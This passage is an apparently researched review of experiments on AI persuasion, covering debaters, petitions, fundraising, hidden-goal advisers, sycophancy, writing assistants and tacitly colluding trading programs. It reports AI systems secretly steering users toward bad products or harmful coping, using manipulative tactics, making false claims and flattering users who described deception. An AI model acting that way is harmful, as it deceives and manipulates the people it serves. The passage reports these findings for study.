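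The training that a company gives its model after the initial, very expensive stage also made a large difference. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size and couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. They predicted from their trend line that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would produce a smaller gain of 3.2 points. Persuasiveness can evidently rise a good deal between two versions of one product, whether or not the developer intended it.

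Personal information helped surprisingly little, adding less than one point with each of the three methods the team tried. Some of these methods gave the system a participant's age, gender, party and ideology as well as the reasons for their opinion. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) similarly found that messages tailored to readers in the United States were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. So far, little evidence supports the fear that AI will persuade people by studying their psychological profiles. However, a chatbot can adapt to what people tell it even if it knows nothing about them beforehand, so these comparisons measure only the effect of the extra information. An assistant might also learn much more about someone in a year than the dozen facts collected by a questionnaire.

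Argyle and colleagues also found that interactive messages had no clear advantage over a generic one, which contradicts the British result. Hackenburg's team had many more participants and found an advantage for conversation with both of the models they tested this way. Their estimate is probably the better guide, at least for recent models and British issues.

Of eight persuasion strategies, telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques that political scientists have recommended for human campaigners, appealing to the listener's moral values and listening at length before arguing, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more checkable claims generally persuaded more people, and each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

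When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. The researchers had an AI with web search rate 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. On a sample of the claims, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, given the model and methods used, shifted opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

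The team tested whether the chatbots persuaded people by lying. When told to make up information, one large model made somewhat more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems more like a by-product of asking for many facts, perhaps because a model runs short of true ones that help its case. Vargiu and Nai note that in the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, across countries and models. Rand thought this was probably because the models had learned from inaccurate right-leaning material on the internet.

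### AI against canvassers and champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in three experiments on political attitudes. A fourth experiment dealt with charitable donations. The researchers preregistered all four, publicly fixing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

Each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals and was then randomly matched with an AI or a live human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuading AIs, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were all instructed to supply information. They shifted opinion by about 13 points.

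The researchers gave the humans many advantages. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They earned wages and a bonus for each conversation, and could win up to £1,000 more. Canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, earned £140 an hour.

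| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The best human, a coached debater, scored an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the first two experiments. The estimation method pulls individual scores towards the group average because nobody held enough conversations for a precise measurement. Without this adjustment, three of 318 scores were significantly above the AI's, fewer than expected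 by chance.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. Their persuasion improved by one point, which could easily have been chance. The coached debaters' gap in the table comes from the second experiment alone, in which the AI did a little better than its overall average.

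The result is strong evidence that current AI can beat skilled people at persuading strangers by text. It is weaker evidence that AI can beat canvassers on a doorstep, who can use their voice and manner, or debaters in a hall. The researchers acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested, and that people may listen more to a friend or their own doctor than to any stranger.

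### Why more claims may persuade more

In the first experiment a debater's average reply contained 54 words and took 95 seconds. The AI's contained 294 words and arrived in less than a second. Hackenburg and Wagner's team think this difference explains most of the AI's lead, by the following steps:

1. The AI can write a long reply almost instantly.
2. It fills the reply with checkable claims, about 37 over a whole conversation.
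3. People who read more claims change their opinion further.

The third step could happen in several ways. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. Readers might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right.

To test the explanation, the team made some of the AIs write like debaters, with replies of about 50 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. The models' replies only loosely matched the requested length, so the researchers corrected the target every day. They calculated it as (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the average length they wanted, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. For example, if they wanted an average of 51 words and the first half of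 the sample had averaged 57, the target for the second half would be 45.

The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and lost its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

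The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in results between 13 human and AI groups in the first two experiments. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no reliable difference between human and AI persuaders. Schoenegger and colleagues had earlier linked a language model's advantage over people to its more emphatic wording. That explanation doesn't work here, because the AIs used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

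This is a good but incomplete case. The researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. They also never varied the number of claims on its own. In an analysis that included both the number of claims and the number of words, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion, but messages with more claims may also differ in other ways.

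The number of claims alone also doesn't explain the coached debaters' results. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of four or five, but they did as well as a slowed AI that made 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or something besides the number of claims was helping them. An AI that learned to do the same while keeping its speed might be more persuasive than any in these experiments.

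The chat rules may also have exaggerated the AI's lead. To keep human persuaders from using AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and nobody could start typing until the other person had replied. A real campaign worker could paste in long, prepared answers to common objections, which might reduce the AI's speed advantage, though the worker would still have to find an answer that fitted the conversation.

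Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

The participants were poor at spotting falsehoods, but an automated fact-checker with access to the transcripts could find many of them. Harmful influence may still go unnoticed in private conversations, because usually only the company running the chatbot has the transcripts. Even a perfect fact-checker would miss an argument built on true but one-sided claims.

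### How long the changes last

The American election experiment has the weakest evidence on persistence, although it received a good deal of news coverage. Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. The team calculated how far each person's change right after the conversation predicted the change that remained at the follow-up, and concluded that about a third of the effect had survived. The figure would be about a quarter if everyone who didn't respond had gone back to their original opinion.

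But the calculation includes everyone who changed their rating and kept the new one, whatever the cause. The researchers argue that other causes are unlikely, because only minutes had passed between the first two ratings. A simpler test compares the people who talked to one chatbot with those who talked to the other. At the follow-up, their ratings differed by less than one point, about a quarter of the original 2.9 points, and that difference could have been chance. Stated votes showed a gain of 3 percentage points for Harris and none for Trump.

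The British evidence is firmer because the initial effect was larger. Hackenburg and Tappin's team still found 36% to 42% of the original shift a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. Rand, who also worked on that study, told AFP the figure was around half.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and Wagner's team again contacted the participants in their own experiments. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people responded, five to ten months after their conversations (the median was ten). Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the human persuaders'.

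About 14% of the AI's original 12.9-point effect remained. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and roughly a third of the participants didn't return, though adjusting for the missing people didn't remove the AI's advantage. The estimate could be fairly inaccurate, but the decline is far too large to be due to chance.

Together, the British studies suggest that most of the change disappears quickly but a small part lasts. If people lost 60% of the remaining change every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that a few participants changed their minds for good, or that many kept a slight lean towards what they had heard.

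The remaining effect also counters a common criticism of such experiments, that participants just give the answer they think the researchers want. Participants might do that minutes after a conversation, but it is harder to see why they would do it ten months later, and why they would do it more often if their partner had been an AI whose identity they had not been told.

The decline is a serious obstacle for anyone trying to control public opinion. One conversation has little effect after a year, so a persuader would have to repeat the conversations or hold them shortly before people make a decision. These experiments don't show what happens when someone talks to the same assistant every day. Repetition might maintain the original effect or add to it, or people might get bored and stop listening. Barnes's argument about AI companions depends on which of these happens, and that can't be determined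 from a single 14-minute conversation.

### How far the results apply outside a survey

Every participant in the British experiments was an online worker paid to take part. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would choose to spend that long discussing housing policy with an unknown campaigner. In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but stayed for an average of seven. This suggests people found the conversations interesting once they had started, but it doesn't show that a campaign could get them to start.

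The researchers regard attention as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion. Their most effective chatbots needed someone to read long messages full of facts, which is hard to get people to do outside a paid survey. The everyday assistants Barnes had in mind would get that attention more easily, but they would have to bring up politics unprompted or wait for users to do so. The experiments tested neither situation.

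Participants in these conversations also heard only one side and gave their opinion before anyone could reply to it. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside an experiment, many messages compete for attention and people can ignore sources they don't like.

It is less clear whether people would resist if they knew what the chatbot was doing. Lin and colleagues report that they told American participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They explained only afterwards that it had instructions to persuade. Nature Asia's (2025) press summary of the election experiments said instead that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. By Lin and colleagues' account, the American result measures persuasion by an AI that people had reason to think impartial. An openly partisan chatbot might be less persuasive, although Hackenburg and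 Wagner's team say that labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive in earlier research.

The experiments also share researchers and methods. Rand and Lin worked on both of the 2025 studies, and Hackenburg led both of the British ones. All three teams used online participants, typed conversations and 100-point scales, so any weakness in that approach could bias all their results in the same direction. Argyle and colleagues, a separate team, found less benefit from interaction. A replication by other researchers, with people who had not signed up to be surveyed, would be more useful than another large sample from the same source.

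Finally, nobody checked how the participants voted. Some of the Canadians who switched to Carney or Poilievre after eight minutes with a chatbot may have switched back before election day or not voted.

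## Experiments on changing actions and decisions

People often hold an opinion for years without acting on it. They also act without changing their minds, as when someone asks them to give to a charity they already like and they do. An experiment that measures only opinions can therefore overstate or understate an AI's influence on what people do.

In experiments that measured some actions directly, chatbots got people to sign real petitions, give away money and prefer worse products, often without the people realising that the chatbot was steering them. But the sums were tiny, and many of the choices were hypothetical.

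### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers assigned each participant one of several real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs on farms. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes to an AI instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

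To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who finished. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The researchers changed the instructions and some of the petitions between the two experiments, so the larger effect in the second doesn't show that AI became more persuasive.

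The first experiment also included other ways to help the organisation. People who had talked to the persuading AI gave it 8p more of their study bonus on average. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could have switched the money to another charity. In a deliberately tedious task, participants could click up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3p per click. The AI added only 2.3 clicks, and this gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the child poverty petition. This weak result may mean that the AI's influence shrinks as the action becomes more of a nuisance, although a single task can't establish that.

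The team's review of earlier experiments with canvassers or direct messages found that the effects on signing were as large as those in many of these experiments, and often larger. However, the earlier experiments varied a great deal, and their participants, unlike everyone in this study, had not been paid to sit through a conversation.

### Why opinions are a poor guide to actions

The team also compared versions of the persuading AI. The first experiment had 15, made by giving five models three kinds of instructions, and the second had eight, each with a different strategy. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

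The mismatch between changing opinions and changing actions was clearest for facts and evidence. In the second experiment, an AI told to supply information about the issue was among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, adding 16.2 points. An AI that helped people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, and one that asked for a series of growing commitments added 20.6. The most effective version could choose freely among all the strategies and added 23.7. Packing a conversation with claims seems to explain much of AI's lead over human debaters in changing opinions, but it doesn't explain these results.

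The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who already supported it. This makes sense, because someone who already wants fewer children to grow up poor doesn't need convincing, only a push to act. Getting supporters to turn out can matter as much to a political campaign as winning over opponents, and experiments that measure only opinions would miss most of the AI's effect on supporters.

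These results don't mean that opinions and actions are unrelated. The correlations compare versions of the AI, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were also the ones who signed. The eight strategies in the second experiment also had fairly similar effects on signing, all between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which leaves little variation to correlate with changes in opinion. With only eight or 15 versions to compare, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that the AI that changes opinions the most in an experiment would also be the best at getting people to act.

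### Raising money against professionals

AI had beaten canvassers at changing political opinions, and Hackenburg and Wagner's team compared the two at fundraising in their fourth experiment. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and used the same charity in the experiment. Participants talked by text to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, or had a neutral conversation with an AI, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

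Compared with the neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p, a difference of 14.7p, or 14.7% of the bonus. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors who talked to the AI gave about 13p more than donors who talked to a canvasser.

About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but its result fits the steep decline they found in the effects on opinions.

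The effect wore off, which would limit its use to a charity looking for regular donors, but the original donations had already been made. A persuader who wants a single action, such as a vote or a bank transfer, needs the influence to last only until the person acts. The fading of persuasion therefore protects much less against harmful actions than against lasting changes in public opinion.

### Advice on policy, money and health

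Many people gladly sign petitions and make donations. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who compared conversations with Gemini 3 Pro to one-sided cards, also studied decisions about people's own money and health.

The researchers used two versions of the AI. They told one to pursue its hidden goal with specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They gave the other a hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A separate AI then checked the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other version.

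The second figure is more worrying because it suggests that a model may turn to manipulation when someone just gives it a side to argue. Both figures are rough, because the checking AI was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

In the financial task, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. They divided it again after the conversation or the cards. They then received a bonus of about $1, which they could keep or invest in the plan they had just made. The researchers told them that a simulation based on past markets would decide whether the bonus doubled, stayed the same or halved.

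Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread as how many times more common an outcome was. Some people initially put most of their money in the fund that the AI or the cards would argue against. Of those who talked to the AI told to manipulate, 327 switched to the other fund and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327/175, or 1.87. Of those who read cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 153/282, or 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 divided by 0.54, or about 3.4. But 65% of the AI group and 35% of the card group switched, so switching was not quite twice as common with the AI.

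The researchers' other counts can be turned into percentages in the same way.

| What participants did | Read cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
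| Health: switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

People's preferences changed much more than their actions. The AI told to manipulate increased switching between funds by 30 points compared with the cards, but increased investment of the bonus by only 10. On policy, it had a clear effect on petitions, but the differences in donations could have been due to chance. In the health task, neither version had a reliable effect on what people did. Part of the gap between preferences and actions arises because the rows on switching include only people who started on the other side, while the rows on actions include everyone. The investment result is also hard to interpret because people invested in whatever plan they had settled on. Talking to the AI may have made them more confident in their own plan without making them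 more obedient.

Only the policy conversations were checked for manipulative tactics. In those, the AI told to manipulate used such tactics more than three times as often as the other version but got about the same results. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs, while attacks on some other group and attempts to make people doubt the sources around them correlated with more. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to fear when it was already failing to persuade. In the health task, the instruction to manipulate did affect how many people switched, so the tactics might matter more for some decisions than others.

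In some ways, the setting made it easy to influence people. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations asking for donations, so participants had no experience of them or loyalty to them. Outside the experiment, an investor could look up a fund or ask a friend about it. Results in India also differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, which makes it risky to apply any of these percentages to people elsewhere.

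### Advisers with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when an AI assistant secretly works against the person who asked it for help. They recruited 233 people and gave about half of them a description of what a shopper needed, for example a fitness tracker within a certain budget, and four products to rate. One product suited the shopper, one looked like a scam, one cost more than the budget, and one was cheap at first but came with a subscription that would eventually cost too much.

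Participants then discussed the choice with one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the products again. The first version tried to help them. The second had secret instructions to promote one of the bad products, with a scoring system that gave it 100 points for success, 50 if the person chose a different bad product and none if they chose the right one. The third had the same instructions and a list of established psychological tactics.

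People who talked to either manipulative version moved to a bad product in about 60% of cases, compared with 28% for the helpful version. (The paper's abstract gives 36% for the helpful version, but the effect sizes in its results fit 28%.) The other half got advice on personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. They moved to a harmful way of coping in about 42% of cases with the manipulative versions and 13% with the helpful one.

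The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these rates, which agrees with the DeepMind result. A dishonest company may therefore need no knowledge of psychology to misuse an assistant, because it can just give the model a goal. The tactics may even have made the hidden motive easier to notice. Of the people who shopped with the tactical version, 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the version that had only the goal. Each group had about 40 people, so the difference is roughly six people. Large majorities in both groups still called the AI helpful.

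However, the participants were spending imaginary money for an imaginary shopper and had little reason to be careful. Those who used the helpful version also made many bad choices, so careless rating or ordinary bad advice probably caused some of the shift. The difference between the groups is too large to dismiss, but the share of real customers who would fall for the same advice could be much lower.

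In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, played a city mayor and divided funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They showed their plan to an AI, discussed it, and then submitted a final version. The AI was GPT-3.5, now long out of date, with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant.

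Democrats who consulted the conservative AI cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who consulted the liberal AI cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. Both groups moved away from their party's usual priorities after a short exchange. Nearly half of the participants in this task asked the AI for its opinion.

The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but raised different topics. The conservative AI brought up citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one brought up equality and vulnerable residents. No single sentence of such advice would be enough to prove bias.

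About 54% of the people who used a biased AI recognised that it was biased. As far as the researchers could tell, they were influenced about as much as those who did not. If that is right, telling people about a bias may not protect them from it. But the comparison is weak, because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign who would notice the bias. People who said they knew more than average about AI seemed slightly harder to influence, though the evidence for this was patchy too.

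### Writing assistants

A writing assistant can influence people without giving any advice. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some people wrote about social media with biased suggestions from an assistant. Few of them noticed the bias. The researchers had 500 other people judge the finished posts, and they surveyed the writers afterwards. The assistant had changed the opinions in both the posts and the survey answers, so anyone reading the posts would also have seen opinions it had influenced.

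Jakesch and three of his co-authors later worked on a study that found the effect again on other issues, as its title indicates: *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), cited in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). A replication by largely the same people is less convincing than one by independent researchers, but it makes a fluke less likely.

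*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people writing alone search their memories for ideas, while people writing with an AI spend more of their time judging its suggestions and building on them. If the assistant keeps suggesting the benefits of social media, a writer may reject the sillier suggestions and still never think of the drawbacks. Even careful writers could be influenced this way, because checking each suggestion doesn't supply the ideas they would have had without it.

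Readers may also get the wrong idea of what a writer thinks when AI helped write the text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies this problem, which could affect anyone who judges public opinion from what people write. For example, a member of parliament who receives a thousand letters drafted with the same assistant may misjudge how strongly the senders feel.

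### Assistants that flatter

An assistant can also distort decisions through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, even when nobody has given it a side to support. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. The 49% is a relative figure, so if people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60.

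In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. A possible reason, according to a 2025 preprint of the same paper, is that the flattering AI was less likely than a non-flattering version to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering AI's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trains its models to please users could produce this harm without intending to, and might lose customers by fixing it. The company would get little warning from complaints, because the people receiving the bad advice like it.

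Cheng and colleagues measured what people were willing to do, so the experiments don't show how many apologies the AI prevented. Someone who feels in the right after talking to a chatbot may feel differently the next time they see their friend.

### From small stakes to large decisions

None of these experiments tested ministers, judges or fund managers on the decisions they make at work. The professional canvassers and champion debaters took part only as persuaders, and the people who played mayor in the budget task were ordinary volunteers. Fisher and colleagues mention earlier studies in which biased AI text influenced medical classifications and hiring decisions in education, but those studies used fixed text instead of conversation, and the tasks were often fictional.

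Professionals may be harder to influence than amateurs, because they know their subject and usually have colleagues who check their work. But they are also busy, and many rely on others to summarise documents and draft replies. An AI that took over this work could influence them as the biased writing assistant did, without arguing with them. Experiments on amateurs can't show whether professionals' knowledge and colleagues' checks outweigh this reliance.

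Researchers can't ethically persuade people to ruin themselves, so they use small bonuses and invented products and have to guess how the results would change with more at stake. People probably take more care over their life savings than over a £1 bonus. These results also don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about getting people to act against their own interests, because the people who chose bad fitness trackers didn't have to pay for them.

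But people give up very little when they vote, or when they take some other actions that can add up to serious harm. In a bank run, each customer who moves their savings to another bank may lose nothing and feel sensible for doing it. The petition experiments are fairly direct evidence about actions like these, if the persuader can get people's attention without paying for it.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about harm that depends on one person making one terrible decision. A fraudster who can approach 10,000 employees, and needs only one of them to send a payment, can succeed even if nearly everyone refuses. But someone who wants a central bank to set the wrong interest rate can target only a few people, who will discuss the decision first. A 20-point rise in signatures would help any campaign, but it can't be used to estimate how likely those few people are to take bad advice.

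## Simulated markets and tests of trading agents

A trading program can take money from people, or move a price they depend on, without persuading or even communicating with anyone. Researchers mostly study this by building artificial markets and letting programs trade in them. In these markets, simple learning programs have often ended up sharing profits that competition should have removed, although nobody told them to cooperate. Large language models do so less reliably. Very few of these experiments test whether an AI would manipulate a market on purpose.

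### How a program learns to trade

Many of these experiments use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face, such as last period's price, and a column for each action, such as a quantity to buy. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit that the action will bring in that situation, now and later. The program acts, sees its profit and adjusts the cell:

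new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α sets how far one experience changes the estimate, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 50. The program earns 10 and reaches a situation where the best action has an estimate of 60. This experience implies a value of 10 + 0.95 × 60 = 67, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 50 to 67, which brings it to 51.7.

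The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random, because otherwise it might never find a better one. These random choices become rarer as training goes on. The program has no theory of the market and no information about who the other traders are.

Training a trading agent in a real market would be slow and lose real money. A simulation also lets researchers rerun a moment with one decision changed, which nobody can do on a real exchange. Trading firms have similar reasons to use simulated markets, and hedge funds often train their programs in them before trading for real.

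### Prices that rise without an agreement

Firms in a cartel agree to keep their prices high. Tacit collusion keeps prices high without any agreement or communication. The best-known simulation of it is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 paper by the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. In its basic game, two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products, and each gradually loses customers as its price rises above its rival's. Without being told to, the programs learned from their profits to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them.

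Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran the game again and forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In the next period, the rival program cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the program that cut first lost money overall.

Researchers describe such results with a collusion index:

collusion index = (learned profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

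If the programs earn 160 when competitors would earn 100 and a monopoly would earn 200, the index is (160 − 100)/(200 − 100), or 0.6. An index of 0 means ordinary competition, and 1 means that the programs earn as much as a perfect cartel. Some researchers calculate a similar index from prices or quantities. The index doesn't measure how much money is at stake, so it can be high even when a cartel would earn hardly more than competitors.

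### A market of informed traders

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) looked for tacit collusion in a simulated financial market. In each period, traders buy and sell a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. A few speculators, two in the main version, know what the asset will be worth. Noise traders trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Other investors ignore news and buy more whenever the price falls below the asset's average value. A market maker sets the price. It sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders but can't tell who placed them.

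The speculators' own buying raises the price they pay. In an invented example, an asset usually worth 100 will be worth 112, and each unit a speculator buys raises the price by 1. Two competing speculators would buy 4 units each, raising the price to 108 and leaving a profit of 4 per unit, or 16 each. If both held back and bought 3, the price would rise only to 106 and each would earn 18. But if one bought 3 and the other bought 4, the price would be 107, and the first would earn 15 and the second 20. Each therefore has a reason to cheat by buying more, so the higher profits can last only if something stops them.

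Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs whose only inputs were the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. In the main version with little noise trading, the collusion index was about 0.75, and profits were about 10% higher than under competition. In the invented example, each speculator would earn about 17.5 instead of 16. The gain is small despite the high index because even a perfect cartel would not earn much more than competitors do in this setting.

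### Two routes to the same profits

The programs reached these profits in two different ways, depending on the market. One was to punish cheating. They learned this when there was little noise trading and there were many inattentive investors, because the price then showed fairly clearly whether everyone had held back. The learning went roughly as follows:

1. At first the programs act mostly at random. Aggressive trading does well against random rivals, so its estimates rise.
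2. As random choices become rarer, the programs trade aggressively against each other, and their profits and estimates fall.
3. Occasional experiments show that holding back pays better after a period in which the price moved only moderately.
4. When all the programs hold back, the next price move is moderate too, so the pattern continues.
5. After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the highest estimate, so they all return to it for a while. This punishes whoever caused the move, although none of the programs has a concept of punishment.

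The researchers tested this explanation by adding unexpected orders from noise traders. An order about 0.25% the size of a speculator's usual order did not change what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5% to 15% made them trade more aggressively in the following period, by about the same amount regardless of the order's size. When the researchers stopped the programs from seeing the last price, the index fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the programs were using the price to monitor each other.

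The other route was a shared learning error, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". When noise traders place large orders, an aggressive trade can lose a lot of money through bad luck. The program then lowers its estimate for that trade and stops making it, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. Good luck makes the estimate too high, but the program keeps repeating the trade until later results bring the estimate down. Over time, the programs abandon aggressive trading even though it would be profitable, and all of them profit from one another's mistake.

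It appeared when there was a lot of noise trading. It also appeared when there were few inattentive investors, whatever the amount of noise. In one test, the researchers forced a program to trade more aggressively for one period. It made more money at the other program's expense, but the other program did not respond, and the first then went back to its old strategy.

Both routes did the same kinds of damage. As collusion increased, the market became less liquid, so an order of a given size moved the price further. Prices also contained less information and were further from the asset's true value. In the invented example, the price rises to 106 instead of 108 when the true value is 112. In the main version with little noise, each speculator earned about 54 units of the model's money, and the inattentive investors lost about 108 in total. Most of this came from the speculators' better information,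 and only about 5 of each speculator's 54 units came from collusion.

### Whether this counts as collusion

The columnist Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025). The paper's abstract says that the programs had no "agreement, communication, or intent", and Brown asked how anyone can have a secret agreement without an agreement, or do wrong without intent. His objection to the word is fair, but other investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called. Whether the programs had an agreement or intent matters more in law. Dou and colleagues point out that competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, so they may have no case against programs that have neither.

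Tran and Yu use a narrower definition, under which an outcome is collusive only if rivals respond to cheating strongly enough to make it unprofitable. By this definition, the shared learning error is not collusion. It would also need a different remedy, because a trader who noticed the error could profit by breaking the pattern.

Tran and Yu also found the learning error when they trained their own Q-learning traders. With less noise, the traders responded to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. Dou and colleagues' theory would predict this because the market had no inattentive investors. The result supports the learning-error route but is not an independent test of the other route.

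### Language models that set prices

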